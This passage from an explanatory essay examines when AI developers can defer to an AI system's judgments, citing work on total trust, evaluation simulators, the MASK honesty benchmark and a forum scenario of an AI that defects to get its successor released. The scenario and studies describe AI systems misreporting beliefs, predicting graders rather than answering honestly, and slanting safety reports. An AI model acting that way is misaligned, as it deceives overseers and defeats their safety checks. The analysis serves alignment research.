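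The other three conditions depend on somebody noticing a problem. A system that hid its bias well, and whose only peers were copies of it, would trigger none of them unless the developers had evidence that the system didn't have. The rule is also closer to preemption than Lange's description suggests. He says an AI's output should contribute to the user's reasons, not replace them, but under the rule the user should defer whenever no condition applies.

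### Letting the expert's opinions decide

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines deference more exactly, as preferring to base any decision on an expert's probabilities rather than your own.

An older principle, called Reflection, requires you to be 70% sure of something if you learn that an expert is 70% sure of it. The principle fails when experts doubt their own expertise. Suppose an adviser is only 80% sure that she is the best-informed person on a subject. If you assume that she is, you should be certain that she is, but Reflection requires you to be only 80% sure.

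Dorst and colleagues replace Reflection with a principle they call total trust. If you learn only that the expert's estimate of some quantity *X* is at least *t*, your own estimate should be at least *t* as well:

your estimate of *X*, given that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, ≥ *t*.

They prove that this holds for every quantity exactly when you expect to do at least as well in every possible decision by relying on the expert's opinions as by relying on your own. Both conditions are equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours by any reasonable measure.

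Most experts deserve this kind of trust only on some subjects. *Local Trust*, a post based on the paper, describes a weather forecaster called Alice. You think there is a 40% chance of rain. If Alice says 75%, you settle on 70%, because you think she is slightly overconfident. Suppose it rains on 35 of the 50 days when she says 75%, and on all ten days when she says 100%. You can take a bet that wins 28 if it rains and loses 72 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72%.

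| Who decides | Days on which you bet | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| You, without hearing Alice | 0 | 0 |
| Alice, using her own probabilities | 60 | 180 |
| You, after hearing Alice | 10 | 280 |

Alice is clearly the better forecaster, and letting her decide would be wiser than deciding without her. But you do better still by hearing her forecast and correcting it, though only if you are right about her overconfidence. Preemption would rule out that correction.

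### What a system believes and what it reports

Total trust concerns what the expert believes, but the novice sees only what the expert says. The power of attorney in Dorst and colleagues' account also combines the expert's beliefs with the novice's own goals, but an AI system that developers allow to decide will use whatever goals it has. A system whose beliefs deserve total trust might know which methods are safe and still report that all of them are, which would make its reports worthless.

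Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* whether training can close this gap. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. If a system is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers will also be truthful, so rewarding truthful answers might seem a good way to train honesty.

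But a system can earn the same reward by predicting what its grader will approve. If an engineer trains a system to judge whether code is correct, and labels every training example correctly, the system could still learn to predict the engineer's verdict, which will be wrong when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues call such a system an evaluation simulator.

They prove that if, during training, the engineer makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will become an evaluation simulator. Even if the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some on other code, training based only on behaviour is not guaranteed to produce an honest system. The proof doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is, and it assumes idealised systems that act optimally in any circumstances. It also doesn't rule out methods that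 examine a system's internal computations.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the gap between what 30 language models say and what they believe. They gave each model a task with a reason to say something false, such as writing a misleading press statement. They then asked it neutral questions about the same fact several times and treated a consistent answer as its belief. None of the leading models was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, though some of the other responses were evasions rather than lies. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.

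Those models are now old, and the method has a limit that matters more for newer ones. A neutral question reveals a model's belief only if the model has no reason to mislead the person asking. A system that has the goal of getting its successor released has such a reason, however neutrally its developers ask. The benchmark also counted only false statements, but a slanted report might contain only true ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers can sometimes infer what a model takes to be true from its internal computations. When they can't, they have no working definition of honesty to test the model against.

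### Errors placed where they matter most

The 86% figure rests on the assumption that the system's errors fall on questions at random. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, a forum discussion, considers an AI that plans to carry out six-month projects safely and then defect once it has the job of creating its successor. Suppose that five of the developers' 100 questions bear on releasing the successor, and that the system misreports all five and makes five honest mistakes on the rest. Its record is still 90%, and it is still right in 86% of all disagreements. But on those five questions, the developers would get about three right by their own judgement and none by deferring.

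Suppose the developers start with even odds that a method is safe, and that their system is right 90% of the time when it reports honestly. They don't know whether it does, so they have to allow for some chance that it would say "safe" whatever it believed.

| Chance that the system would say "safe" regardless | It says "safe" and the developers agree: probability of safe | It says "safe" and they disagree: probability of safe | It says "unsafe" and they disagree: probability of unsafe |
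|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 86% | 86% |
| 10% | 88% | 76% | 86% |
| 20% | 83% | 69% | 86% |
| 50% | 72% | 54% | 86% |
| 100% | 60% | 40% | It never says this |

In the last row, the report adds no information, so the developers are left with their own 60% judgement. The warning column does not change, because only an honest report can be a warning in this example. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, a warning from a system that tends to reassure deserves more weight than its approval, unless the system exaggerates dangers to seem trustworthy.

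How much they can defer also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one, they need to be 90% sure the model is safe before they release it. An honest system's approval makes them sure enough only if they agree with it. If there is a 10% chance that the system would approve any model, safe or not, its approval isn't enough even when they agree.

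Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thinks that developers under severe time pressure may have no better option than to defer almost completely, but that doing so would be very dangerous and buying more time would be much better. In the example, developers who share the system's favourable view could use that time to reduce the chance that it would approve anything, whatever its merits, to below about 6%. At about 6%, its approval would make them 90% sure.
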